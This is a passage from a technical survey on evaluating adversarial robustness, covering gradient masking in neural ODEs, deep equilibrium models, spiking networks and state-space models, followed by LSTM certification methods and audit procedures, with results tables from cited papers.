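They argue that this block is stable, so a small enough change to its input stays small however long the process runs. But their theorem doesn't specify how small the change must be. In the linear version of the block, a change to the combined state keeps its full length, so the layers that follow still need to be robust to it.

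The next table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 0.031. SONet uses the stable block throughout, while SOBlock uses it only as the first layer of an ordinary residual network. CW is the Carlini-Wagner gradient attack on the logits.

| Network | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | CW | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SONet | 89.4% | 61.6% | 24.3% | 11.2% | 15.1% |
| SOBlock | 91.6% | 62.4% | 55.4% | 0% | 11.7% |
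| Residual network, TRADES training | 76.3% | 45.2% | 44.7% | 39.8% | 66.0% |

The SPSA results are the clearest sign of masking. SPSA ran for 20 steps with 32 samples per step, so its gradient estimates were poor. On a linear loss, an estimate from 32 random directions would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.10 with the true gradient for a CIFAR-10 image. As expected, SPSA was much weaker than PGD on the TRADES network. On SOBlock, however, it left accuracy 44 points lower than 1,000 steps of PGD did.

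Huang and colleagues compared solvers on larger networks to find the cause. Euler's method and RK4 take steps of a fixed size. DOPRI5 estimates its error after each step and uses the estimate to choose the next step's size. If the error exceeds a set tolerance, it retries with a smaller step.

| Solver | SOBlock: PGD, 20 steps | SOBlock: PGD, 1,000 steps | Ordinary neural ODE: PGD, 20 steps | Ordinary neural ODE: PGD, 1,000 steps |
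|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euler or RK4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DOPRI5, tolerance 0.001 | 63.9% | 46.2% | 36.2% | 7.8% |
| DOPRI5, tolerance 0.1 | 71.2% | 63.2% | 42.7% | 13.1% |

Neither SOBlock nor the ordinary neural ODE was at all robust with a fixed-step solver, but even the ordinary neural ODE looked partly robust with DOPRI5, an adaptive solver. Two other adaptive solvers had a similar effect on SOBlock.

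An adaptive solver can mislead PGD because a change to the input also changes the solver's steps. During one attack, DOPRI5 took three steps at first and four after 1,000 iterations, so the network's computation had changed slightly. The solver's numerical errors can also be large. At a tolerance of 0.1, DOPRI5 accepts a typical error per step of 0.1 plus a tenth of the state's size, whereas the attack can change each pixel by at most 0.031.

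The solver is probably only part of the explanation, though. CW also uses gradients, and it fooled SOBlock on every image, so the gradients were useful when the loss was computed from the logits. Overconfident outputs may have flattened the cross-entropy loss that PGD used. Huang and colleagues trained a separate network for each solver, and those networks may have differed in confidence. A cleaner test would be to train one network with DOPRI5, record the solver's steps for an input, and run PGD with those steps fixed.

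### A contractive neural ODE

In *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization*, Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari Trecate (2025) trained a neural ODE with a penalty on the weights that encourages contractivity. They call a process contractive at rate $\rho$ if the distance between any two states shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\rho t}$.

They used Euler's method with ten steps of size 0.01, which avoids the adaptive steps that gave PGD misleading gradients in Huang and colleagues' networks. The activation function's slope always lies between 0.1 and 1, so it can't saturate as an LSTM gate can. Each step changes the state only slightly, so the gradient should pass backwards through it almost unchanged.

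At an L∞ budget of 0.03, the penalty raised accuracy under PGD from 36% to 66% on handwritten digits and from 11% to 26% on clothing images. To check for masking, Zakwan and colleagues made adversarial digits on a network of the same design without the penalty and tried them on the contractive network. Here is the contractive network's accuracy:

| Attack | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
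| FGSM, own gradients | 94.8% | 84.9% | 68.0% |
| FGSM, transferred | 96.9% | 94.4% | 88.3% |
| PGD, own gradients | 94.7% | 84.0% | 64.9% |
| PGD, transferred | 97.0% | 94.9% | 89.3% |

Attacks using the network's own gradients were more effective than attacks transferred from the surrogate at every budget, which is evidence against severe masking. The transferred examples weren't weak in general, since PGD at 0.03 cut the surrogate's own accuracy to 36%.

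One surrogate of the same design doesn't settle the question. Its adversarial examples exploit sensitivities that the penalty was meant to remove, so they would probably transfer poorly even if the contractive network had other weaknesses. Because the two networks share a design, attacks built on the surrogate may also miss weaknesses that come from that design. A convolutional surrogate without the ODE would be a useful addition. So would a gradient-free attack, which needs only 1,568 queries to estimate a full central-difference gradient for a 784-pixel digit.

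Tests with random noise, which use no gradients, give better evidence of a real improvement. Accuracy on digits under Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 rose from 65% to 94%. Masking can't explain that gain, although resistance to random noise doesn't guarantee resistance to an attacker.

It's less clear that contraction is responsible. The paper's condition is that $J + J^\top$ stays below $-\rho I$, where $J$ is the derivative of $f$ with respect to the state. This makes the squared distance between two states shrink at rate $\rho$, so the distance shrinks at only $\rho/2$. With the paper's $\rho = 2$ and total time of 0.1, the condition guarantees that the distance shrinks by about 10%. Accuracy also changed little when Zakwan and colleagues varied $\rho$ from 0.1 to 15. The trained network may contract much more than the condition guarantees, or the penalty may help in another way.

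### Deep equilibrium models

A deep equilibrium model applies one layer $f$ to its state $z$ and the input $x$ until the state stops changing, at a point where $z^* = f(z^*; x)$. It resembles a recurrent network that receives the same input at every time step until it settles. Differentiating both sides of the equation gives

$$\frac{\partial z^*}{\partial x} = \Big(I - \frac{\partial f}{\partial z}\Big)^{-1}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}.$$

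This formula saves memory because it needs only the final state, but it is correct only if that state is an equilibrium. For $f(z;x) = -2z + x$, the equilibrium is $x/3$, so the formula gives a slope of 1/3. A solver that starts at 0 and applies $f$ repeatedly gets $x$, $-x$, $3x$ and then $-5x$. If it stops there, the true slope is −5, and an attacker who relies on the formula moves the input the wrong way.

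Yang, Pang and Liu (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models*, found a similar failure in a real network. They trained a model on PGD examples from CIFAR-10 and limited the solver to eight steps. The solver never came close to an equilibrium; another application of $f$ would still have changed the state by more than 75% of its size. The unrolled gradient in the table is computed by backpropagating through a few updates added after the solver stops.

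| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 78.2% |
| PGD with the equilibrium formula, 10 steps | 80.0% |
| PGD with the equilibrium formula, 1,000 steps | 80.1% |
| PGD with the unrolled gradient, 10 steps | 37.1% |
| PGD with the unrolled gradient, 1,000 steps | 36.4% |
| Square Attack | 6.0% |

With the equilibrium formula, PGD made the model slightly more accurate, and another 990 steps didn't help. PGD did much better with the unrolled gradient, but on at least 30% of the images it still missed an adversarial example that Square Attack found.

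A deep equilibrium model with ordinary training fell to 0% accuracy under ten-step PGD, so the architecture alone doesn't cause false robustness. Adversarial training with a wrong gradient probably rewarded the network for keeping that gradient wrong, as with the earlier image classifier that learned to defeat FGSM. *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained With Equilibrium Propagation?* (2024) notes that several earlier evaluations of equilibrium models also used approximate gradients, which raised concerns about gradient obfuscation.

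Yang and colleagues restored the equilibrium either by allowing at least 18 solver steps or by training with the unrolled gradient. The second method reduced the remaining error to 4% even with eight steps.

Even a model that reaches equilibrium can seem more robust than it is if the attack uses the equilibrium state but the answer comes from another. When Yang and colleagues read the answer from an early solver state of a 50-step model, the model kept 74% accuracy under attacks through the final state but only 12% under an attack through an intermediate state. Similarly, an attack on an LSTM that stops early or averages its hidden states must use the loss on the output the model returns.

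After these corrections, the models were still substantially robust. The best smaller model averaged its solver states and kept 47.1% accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with 48.5% for a residual network of similar size. The larger model kept 54.1% under AutoAttack, compared with 52.2% for its residual counterpart, so Yang and colleagues describe it as slightly more robust. But PGD reduced the larger model to 51.7%, so it no longer leads if each network is judged by its lowest accuracy.

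Ten-step PGD beat AutoAttack, which is also unusual. Yang and colleagues suggest that AutoAttack overfits to gradients taken from one set of states. Since those gradients are approximate, a stronger attack might lower the scores further.

### Spiking networks and surrogate gradients

Units in a spiking network communicate through brief signals, loosely modelled on those of nerve cells. Each unit has a membrane potential $V$ that builds up as signals arrive and leaks away over time. In a common version, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron,

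$$V_t = \lambda \tilde V_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)\,W s^{\text{in}}_t, \qquad s_t = H(V_t - V_{\text{th}}).$$

Here $s^{\text{in}}_t$ holds the incoming spikes, and $\tilde V_{t-1}$ is the previous potential, or zero if the neuron has just fired. The constant $\lambda$ works like a fixed forget gate. The step function $H$ outputs 1 (a spike) if the potential is above the threshold $V_{\text{th}}$ and 0 otherwise.

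A step function has a slope of zero everywhere except at the threshold, where the slope is undefined. Programs therefore keep the step in the forward pass but replace its slope with a smooth bump in the backward pass. This replacement is the surrogate gradient. It has nothing to do with the surrogate model in a transfer attack. One common choice is

$$g(u) = \frac{\alpha}{2\big[1+(\tfrac{\pi}{2}\alpha u)^2\big]}, \qquad u = V - V_{\text{th}}.$$

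The parameter $\alpha$ controls the bump's sharpness. With $\alpha = 2$, the surrogate slope falls from 1 at the threshold to 0.09 at a distance of 1. With $\alpha = 20$, it falls from 10 to 0.01. A sharp bump is closer to the real step but gives most neurons almost no gradient, while a wide bump gives more neurons a usable but less accurate gradient. Either kind of error can build up over layers and time steps.

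*Attacking the Spike* (2022) warns that a spiking network can look robust only because the attack uses a badly chosen surrogate gradient. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion* (2023) criticises earlier evaluations for attacking only with the surrogate used in training, and proposes trying several surrogates. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) follows this approach and adds Square Attack, which needs no surrogate.

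Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, go further and choose a separate sharpness for each neuron, time step and input. They measure how far a neuron's potential typically is from the threshold during the attack and set

$$\alpha = \frac{\omega}{\text{average of } |u|},$$

where $\omega$ is a constant that they tune for the attack. Neurons near the threshold get a sharp bump, and neurons far from it get a wide one. They also replaced APGD with their own optimiser, SA-PGD, which adapts the step size for each input number.

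The table shows attack success rates, so higher numbers mean less robust networks. Each attack had a budget of 8/255 and 100 steps. The parallel spiking neuron has no reset, and its potential at each time step can depend on all the other time steps.

| Data, neuron and training | Accuracy, no attack | APGD, training surrogate | SA-PGD, adaptive surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, leaky neuron, PGD examples | 78.7% | 75.4% | 88.4% |
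| CIFAR-10, leaky neuron, TRADES | 81.1% | 66.3% | 79.6% |
| CIFAR-10, parallel neuron, PGD examples | 77.4% | 78.5% | 98.6% |
| CIFAR-100, leaky neuron, PGD examples | 51.9% | 88.2% | 93.2% |
| CIFAR10-DVS, leaky neuron, PGD examples | 79.7% | 36.1% | 49.1% |

The share of attacks that failed dropped from 24.6% to 11.6% for the first network and from 21.5% to 1.4% for the parallel neurons, so almost all of the parallel neurons' remaining robustness was false. HART, another existing method, succeeded on only 44.7% of inputs with the parallel-neuron network and would have made it look far more robust.

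Better gradients improved the attack more than the new optimiser did. With the training surrogate, SA-PGD did no better than APGD on the first network. Switching to the smooth bump above, with one well-chosen sharpness for all neurons, raised SA-PGD's success rate from 75.1% to 84.0%. Adapting the sharpness to each neuron raised it to 88.4%. An evaluator can therefore get much of the benefit by trying different surrogate shapes and a range of sharpness values.

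The supplement to the conference version, *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks* (2026), helps explain why the training surrogate did badly. For the leaky neurons, the surrogate was a triangle function that is exactly zero when the potential is more than 1 from the threshold. Neurons outside that range pass no gradient back, even if a change within the budget could make them fire. The supplement also shows that the loss under the new attack levels off only near 1,000 steps, so the 100-step results may still overstate robustness.

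Comparing attacks after only a few steps can rank them wrongly. Lun, Feng and colleagues proposed a surrogate that adapts to the spread of membrane potentials in *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*. Contrary to their findings, Wang and colleagues found that APGD succeeded less often with this surrogate (69.3%) than with the training surrogate (75.4%). Wang and colleagues point out that earlier studies compared the methods after only ten PGD steps, which may favour attacks that start fast and then stall.

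The effect of running the network for longer was less clear. When Wang and colleagues doubled the number of time steps from four to eight, their attack's success rate fell from 88.4% to 79.7%, and ordinary accuracy barely changed. The longer network may be more robust, or its gradients may be less useful. We can't tell which from the results, because all the attacks they compared used gradients. Testing both versions with Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, would help.

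Some defences change the property that makes the gradient hard to estimate. *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reduces the number of neurons near their thresholds by 40%. Like pushing an LSTM's gates towards 0 or 1, this could provide real protection, but it also shrinks the gradient. The paper presents a smoother loss surface as evidence that the defence works, but a network with masked gradients could also have a smooth loss surface.

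*Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) links the natural robustness of some spiking networks to sparse input gradients, which make harmful input changes harder to find. This difficulty for gradient attacks doesn't show that such changes are absent.

### A spiking object detector

*Fluently Lying* argues against gradient masking in EMS-YOLO, a spiking object detector that runs for five time steps. The attack was ten steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255, aimed at lowering the detector's total confidence. The detector kept 71% of its detections, but nearly all of them were wrong. Its mean average precision, a standard accuracy score from 0 to 1, fell from 0.528 to 0.042.

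PGD removed 92% of the detector's accuracy, so its gradients were clearly useful to an attacker. Masking could at most explain why so many detections survived. Besides the failed transfer attacks, the paper reports that longer attacks removed more detections, with 100 steps of APGD removing 89%. This is good evidence that the gradients kept pointing towards the attacker's goal.

However, it also suggests that the ten-step attack was too weak. PGD removed 75% of detections at a budget of 2/255 but only 29% at 8/255, so at the larger budget it must have missed perturbations that remove far more detections. It may have overshot, since its step size was a quarter of the budget, or there may be mild masking that a longer attack can overcome.

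The paper's third argument comes from a modified attack that also tries to disturb the membrane potentials. The modification increased the relative accuracy loss by 2.4 percentage points on EMS-YOLO and by at most 0.5 on three other spiking detectors. EMS-YOLO's mean average precision with no attack was about 0.5, so the 2.4-point increase is a drop of only about 0.013. The paper reports that scores without an attack varied by up to 0.03 between runs, so this result adds little. The paper leaves query-based attacks and the full AutoAttack suite to future work.

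### State-space models

A state-space model carries information through a sequence with a linear update:

$$x_k = \bar A x_{k-1} + \bar B u_k, \qquad y_k = \bar C x_k .$$

If the matrices are fixed, as in the S4 model, an input at step $k$ affects the output at step $n$ through $\bar C \bar A^{\,n-k}\bar B$. This product is the derivative of the output with respect to the input, and it is the same for large and small changes. If it is close to zero, the recurrence really has lost the input, and no change within the budget can have a large, hidden effect like the one in the tanh example. Masking can still arise in the nonlinear layers between these recurrences, in the softmax or through training. The newer Mamba model computes $\bar B$, $\bar C$ and the size of each time step from the input, so these quantities can behave more like gates.

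Qi, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models*, tested several such models on images read one pixel at a time. The next table shows accuracy on handwritten digits, each read as a sequence of 784 steps, with an attack budget of 0.3. Mega combines a simple fixed recurrence with attention.

| Model | Training | No attack | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
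|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | PGD examples | 53.3% | 99.9% | 0.3% |
| Mamba | PGD examples | 37.2% | 99.9% | 0.5% |
| S4 | TRADES | 99.3% | 99.1% | 89.0% |
| Mamba | TRADES | 98.8% | 98.9% | 53.0% |
| Mega | TRADES | 99.2% | 99.1% | 11.1% |

After training on PGD examples, S4 classified almost every attacked digit correctly but only about half of the unaltered ones. The PGD changes must have made the digits easier to classify, perhaps by adding information about the correct label. Qi and colleagues explain the result as overfitting to PGD.

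The data and the training method mattered more than the length of the recurrence. CIFAR-10 images gave longer sequences than the digits did, at 1,024 steps, yet S4 trained on PGD examples kept 36.2% accuracy under PGD and 30.9% under AutoAttack. On the digits, S4 was much more robust after training with TRADES than after training on PGD examples.

These results show false robustness, but they don't fully identify its cause. The main results combine AutoAttack's four attacks into one score, so it's unclear whether Square Attack was needed or a better gradient attack was enough. The PGD attack on digits was also fairly weak. Its ten steps of 0.04 could move a pixel by at most 0.4, while crossing the budget from edge to edge takes 0.6. Running APGD and Square Attack separately on the same models would show how much of the gap comes from masking.

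Qi and colleagues also argue that Mamba's output errors can explode as its time step $\Delta$ approaches zero, because the formula for $\bar B$ contains an inverse that grows without limit. But the other factors in the formula shrink at least as fast. In one dimension, with $a$ and $b$ the values of $A$ and $B$ before the conversion to discrete steps, the formula reduces to $\bar B = (e^{a\Delta}-1)\,b/a$, which goes to zero. The small-step argument therefore doesn't explain the large errors they measured. After TRADES training on CIFAR-10, the difference between Mamba's features for clean and attacked images grew more than 40-fold as the features passed through the state-space part.

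Other studies compare state-space models for vision with attention models. *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification* (2024) concludes from FGSM and PGD attacks on whole images that VMamba is more robust than Transformers. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (2024) finds that the smaller versions of VMamba resist white-box attacks better than the comparable Swin Transformers, but that the larger versions don't. Given the gaps between PGD and AutoAttack results on digits, these rankings need to be confirmed with stronger and gradient-free attacks.

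These results may not hold for xLSTM, a recent revision of the LSTM, or for RWKV, a recurrent language model design. Their recurrences and gates differ from those of S4 and Mamba, so each needs its own tests.

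## Proofs, combined results and the verdict

Successful attacks set an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy and proofs set a lower bound, so the true figure must lie between the two.

### Two bounds on robust accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which a proof covers the whole budget. For $N$ test inputs, let $p_i$ be 1 if the evaluator has a proof for input $i$ and 0 if not. Let $r_{a,i}$ be 1 if the model still classifies input $i$ correctly under attack $a$. Then

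$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} p_i \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \min_{a} r_{a,i}.$$

The right-hand side is the worst result per example, which counts an input as robust only if every attack failed on it. It is often lower than the score under the strongest single attack, because different attacks fool the model on different inputs. Averaging the attacks' scores is a mistake because one weak attack raises the average. *Auto-ART* found a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case robustness in tests of image classifiers under several kinds of budget.

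The proofs and the attacks must also use the same perturbation budget. LSTM verifiers usually give each time step its own limit of $\varepsilon$. In the L∞ norm, this is the same as one limit of $\varepsilon$ on the whole sequence, but in the L2 norm, changes of length $\varepsilon$ at each of 100 steps have a total length of $10\varepsilon$. A proof for the per-step limit therefore also covers a whole-sequence limit of $\varepsilon$, but an adversarial example found under the per-step limit may exceed the whole-sequence one.

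### Why masking doesn't affect a proof

Interval bound propagation, the simplest method of proof, replaces every number in the network with a range that is certain to contain it. In the earlier example of a nearly closed gate, the loss is $\sigma(40x-8)-0.05x$, with $x$ between −0.3 and 0.3. The sum inside the gate lies between −20 and 4, so the gate's value is at most 0.982. The other term is at most 0.015, so the loss can't exceed 0.997.

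The slope at the original input, which misled FGSM, makes no difference here because the interval covers the whole budget.

The true maximum is 0.967. The interval bound is slightly too high because it uses $x=0.3$ in one term and $x=-0.3$ in the other, which can't both hold. A correct verifier only errs by making bounds too loose, so its proofs are reliable, but failing to prove a model robust doesn't show that the model is weak.

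### Why LSTMs are hard to certify

These errors can grow at every time step. Suppose a cell's forget gate is $\sigma(x_t)$ and its input gate is $\sigma(-x_t)$, so the two always add up to 1. If the cell state starts at 0.5 and the candidate is 0.5 at every step, the cell state stays at exactly 0.5 whatever the inputs are. Interval bounds treat the two gates as independent. With $x_t$ between −1 and 1, each gate lies between 0.27 and 0.73. The interval for the cell state is 0.27 to 0.73 after one step and 0.21 to 0.90 after two, and it approaches 0.18 to 1.36 as the number of steps grows.

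A verifier can avoid much of this error by tracking how each quantity depends on the input, but an LSTM's products make that difficult. A plain recurrent layer applies a curve to one number at a time, and a verifier can enclose the curve between two straight lines. An LSTM also multiplies gates by candidates and cell states, so the verifier must also enclose surfaces such as $\sigma(v)\tanh(z)$, which depend on two numbers.

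The first method to give guarantees for LSTMs came from Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *POPQORN*. They enclose each surface between two planes:

$$\alpha_L v + \beta_L z + \gamma_L \;\le\; \sigma(v)\tanh(z) \;\le\; \alpha_U v + \beta_U z + \gamma_U .$$

The method starts from a class's logit and works backwards through the time steps. It replaces each product with its upper or lower plane, depending on the sign of the product's coefficient. The result is a linear function of the input that the logit can't exceed. If $w_t$ holds its coefficients at time step $t$ and $b$ is its constant term, its largest value under an L∞ budget is

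$$b + \sum_t \big(w_t^\top x_t + \varepsilon\,\|w_t\|_1\big),$$

where $\|w_t\|_1$ is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. A lower bound follows in the same way. If the correct class's lower bound is above every other class's upper bound, no change within the budget can alter the prediction. A binary search then finds the largest $\varepsilon$ for which the proof works.

The planes must enclose the surface over every value that $v$ and $z$ might take. Loose bounds at one step widen the ranges of $v$ and $z$ at the next, which makes the next planes even looser. The table shows the effect on LSTMs that read handwritten digits in 4, 7 or 14 steps. The sizes are measured in the L∞ norm and averaged over the test digits.

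| LSTM | Proven safe up to | Change found by an attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 steps, 32 units | 0.0202 | 0.2546 | 13 |
| 4 steps, 128 units | 0.0218 | 0.3303 | 15 |
| 7 steps, 32 units | 0.0165 | 0.2635 | 16 |
| 14 steps, 32 units | 0.0099 | 0.3148 | 32 |

For the 14-step LSTM, neither the proofs nor the attack settles budgets between about 0.01 and 0.31 on average. Part of this gap may be due to the attack, which was designed to prioritize success over keeping the change small. The proofs were also slow, taking about four hours for 1,000 digits on 16 GPUs with 4 steps and a day with 14. The time rose with the number of steps, and Gong and Poellabauer's speech model has 150.

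Ko and colleagues also report CLEVER scores, which estimate the smallest harmful change and fall between the two bounds. CLEVER relies on the size of gradients near the input, so masked gradients can inflate its scores, which therefore can't replace a proof.

Their method can also certify a prediction against changes to only part of a sequence, which helps in studying masking over time. If an evaluator can prove that no change to the first 60 steps within a given perturbation budget alters the prediction, near-zero gradients at those steps are harmless, because an attack on those steps has no adversarial example to find within that budget.

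Comparing such bounds between time steps is riskier. On digits recorded as pen strokes, the bounds allowed larger changes to later points than to earlier ones. Ko and colleagues attribute this to an early point's effect on everything drawn after it. But bounds for early points are also computed through more steps, so they may be looser. Looseness can't be the whole explanation, though, because the first point had a fairly large bound.

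### Training an LSTM to be certifiable

Certification works much better if the model was trained for it. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) trained film-review classifiers to withstand an attacker who can replace every word with a similar one. The median review had about $10^{31}$ possible versions, far too many to try.

They used interval bounds. For each word, they computed the smallest box that contains the vectors of all its permitted replacements. For each product in the LSTM, they multiplied the end points of the two intervals in all four combinations and kept the lowest and highest results. The resulting intervals give an upper bound on the loss over all permitted versions of the review. Training then minimised a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and this upper bound.

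The table shows results for an LSTM on 1,000 reviews. The attack is a genetic algorithm that repeatedly changes and recombines candidate reviews.

| Training | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| With random word substitutions added | 33.0% | 0.0% |
| With interval bounds | 64.7% | 63.0% |

Gradient masking or a weak attack could have inflated the score of the LSTM in the bottom row by at most 1.7 points. The true score of the LSTM in the middle row could be anywhere from 0% to 33%.

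This LSTM averages its hidden states over the review, and an LSTM whose prediction uses only its last hidden state may be harder to certify. Jia and colleagues say that long computation paths may make the bounds loose for recurrent networks, though they found on synthetic data that LSTMs trained this way can learn long-range dependencies. The guarantee covers only the listed replacement words.

Interval training also lowers accuracy. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) reports that an LSTM's accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 89.1% to 77.6%. On a task with ten question topics, accuracy fell from 74.7% to 54.3%.

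Bouri and Saoud propose a method that needs less computation and penalises a bound on how strongly an LSTM cell can respond to its inputs. They claim 84.3% certified robust accuracy on film reviews, but this matches the LSTM's accuracy under one search attack. Under a different attack, its accuracy was 76.8%. The two attacks use different lists of replacement words, so the scores aren't directly comparable, and neither is a proof. A certificate would require carrying the bound for one cell through every time step and comparing the result with the gap between the logits.

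### LSTM certification in 2025 and 2026

Much of the later work is on finding better planes. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) fits planes to sampled points and then corrects them, because a plane that lies above every sampled point can still cut through the surface between those points. It also adjusts the planes to the prediction being proved, since the tightest plane for each product doesn't always give the tightest final bound.

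Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, choose the upper and lower planes together to keep the solid between them small. In tests on images, speech and film or product sentiment, their verifier, DeepPrism, proved more predictions robust than earlier verifiers did. It is still approximate, but Lin and colleagues note that exact methods for neural networks require a lot of computation and scale poorly.

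Another approach is to split a failed proof into cases. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, look for a unit whose input could be negative or positive and bound the two cases separately. In their illustration, the correct class's logit is at least 0.18 and a rival's is at most 0.21, so the proof fails. After one split, the correct class's lower bound is above the rival's upper bound in both cases (0.23 against 0.19, and 0.27 against 0.17), so the prediction is safe.

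Each further split can double the number of cases, so Lin and Hong split only the units with the most influence on the output. Their method certified more inputs than bounds without splitting, but they tested it on plain recurrent networks, not LSTMs. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (2025) instead bounds how fast a recurrent network's output can change as its input changes, and tests the method on a simulated system of tanks.

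An evaluator in 2026 therefore has a good chance of certifying a small LSTM on short sequences, or one trained for certification. For an ordinary LSTM on long sequences, certified accuracy may well be close to zero whether or not the model is truly robust. The verifier also needs testing. *Auto-ART* notes that a benchmark called SoundnessBench exposed bugs in three established verifiers.

### A worked audit

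Suppose an evaluator tests an LSTM on 1,000 sequences with a single L∞ budget. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Test | Share of sequences |
|---|---|
| Correct with no attack | 96% |
| Correct under FGSM | 71% |
| Correct under long PGD with restarts | 44% |
| Correct under Square Attack | 41% |
| Correct under a transfer attack | 39% |
| Correct under every attack (worst result per example) | 33% (±3 points) |
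| Certified | 12% |

The LSTM withstood PGD on 440 sequences, but other attacks fooled it on 110 of those. Running only PGD would have overstated robust accuracy by at least 11 points, and running only FGSM would have overstated it by at least 38. Averaging the four attacks' scores would have given 49%.

The evaluator can claim that true robust accuracy on these sequences is between 12% and 33% at this budget. For a sample of 1,000, the 95% margin is about 2 points on the lower figure, which is the certified accuracy, and 3 points on the upper figure. Robust accuracy on new sequences from the same source is therefore probably between 10% and 36%. These margins don't account for better attacks, which could lower the upper figure by an unknown amount.

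For 210 sequences, the evaluator has neither a proof of robustness nor a successful attack. Some may have adversarial examples that every attack missed, and others may be safe but too hard to certify. The evaluator therefore can't report that the LSTM is 33% robust, or use the gap between 12% and 33% as a measure of masking. The result also doesn't carry over to a larger budget or another norm.

These scores also don't show that recurrence is the cause. The 110 sequences are good evidence of masking only if PGD was well configured. The evaluator should rerun PGD on those sequences with a logit loss, other step sizes and new starting points. If it then succeeds on 90 of the 110, its earlier failures were mostly due to poor configuration. If it succeeds on only 10, masking is the better explanation, and the gradients at each time step may show where it arises.

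### Matching results to explanations

An LSTM can score well under a gradient attack because its gradients are masked, the attack is weak or faulty, the model ignores the inputs the attacker changed, or the model is really robust. The table shows how common results bear on each explanation. "Ruled out" applies to the inputs on which the result occurred. The third row assumes that the model doesn't give every input the same label.

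| Result | Masking | Weak or faulty attack | Model ignores the changed inputs | Real robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM succeeds where PGD fails | Possible | Likely | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| A transfer or gradient-free attack succeeds where well-tuned PGD fails | Likely | Possible | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| PGD fails even with no limit on changes to the whole sequence | Possible | Possible | Ruled out | Ruled out |
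| Early gradients are near zero, but replacing the early steps changes the label | Possible | Possible, if the code cuts off the gradient | Ruled out | Possible at small budgets |
| Early gradients are near zero, and many different replacements barely change the logits | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely | Likely for early changes only |
| Every attack fails at the chosen budget, and all succeed at large ones | Possible | Possible | Possible for part of the sequence | Possible |
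| A proof covers the budget | Ruled out | Ruled out | Possible | Proven |

Two explanations for an LSTM's apparent robustness can hold at once. For example, its gradients can be masked at early steps while a badly chosen step size weakens the attack at late ones. A model that doesn't use its early inputs is robust to changes in them, but it may also be missing information it needs.

The second-to-last row is the hardest to interpret, and many published claims of robustness rest on results like it. Better evidence that the attack was strong enough would make real robustness more likely, but such evidence is easy to overrate.

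### Passing a checklist is not proof

When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described obfuscated gradients, they listed five warning signs:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
- Attacks without a budget don't always succeed.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget doesn't make attacks more successful.

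They warned that the list might not cover every case, but later papers claimed that a defence had no obfuscated gradients because it showed none of the listed signs.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, present Parametric Noise Injection as a counterexample. This defence adds random noise to a network's weights or activations and learns how strong the noise should be. According to its original evaluation, it shows none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues attacked it with ordinary PGD and then with gradients averaged over 25 random draws of the noise. The table shows accuracy for an image classifier trained on adversarial examples with a budget of 4/255.

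| Network | No attack | PGD | PGD with averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 78.1% | 50.9% | not needed |
| Noise on weights, one strength per layer | 82.0% | 60.6% | 44.5% |
| Noise on weights, one strength per channel | 82.5% | 60.4% | 42.6% |

Under ordinary PGD, the noise seemed to add almost 10 points of robustness, but with averaged gradients, the noisy networks did at least 6 points worse than the network without noise. The 44.5% robustness that remains probably comes from training on adversarial examples, so the result doesn't mean that all of their robustness was false.

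The defence could pass because the noise weakened the gradients without making them useless. PGD still did better than FGSM, for example, so the first sign was absent. Gomes criticises checklists because most of their tests give a yes or no and don't measure how much masking there is.

Popovic and colleagues recommend adding averaged gradients to the checklist but acknowledge that the longer list may still miss some cases. Averaging wouldn't help with an LSTM that has no random components, because every draw would give the same gradient. Such an LSTM could also mask the gradients for its early steps and still pass all five tests without triggering any of Pintor and colleagues' six indicators.

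### Planting an adversarial example

Instead of looking for signs of masking, an evaluator can test whether the attack is able to find an adversarial example that certainly exists. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, do this by changing only the last layer of the model. For each test input, their test works as follows:

1. Sample some points well inside the budget and some exactly at its edge.
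2. Run all of them through the network and record the features, which are the values that reach the last layer.
3. Train a new linear last layer to put the inner points in one class and the edge points in another. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip this input.
4. Run the original attack on the new model, starting from the test input. Every edge point is an adversarial example that the attack could find.
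5. Try about as many random points as the attack made queries, and compare the success rates.

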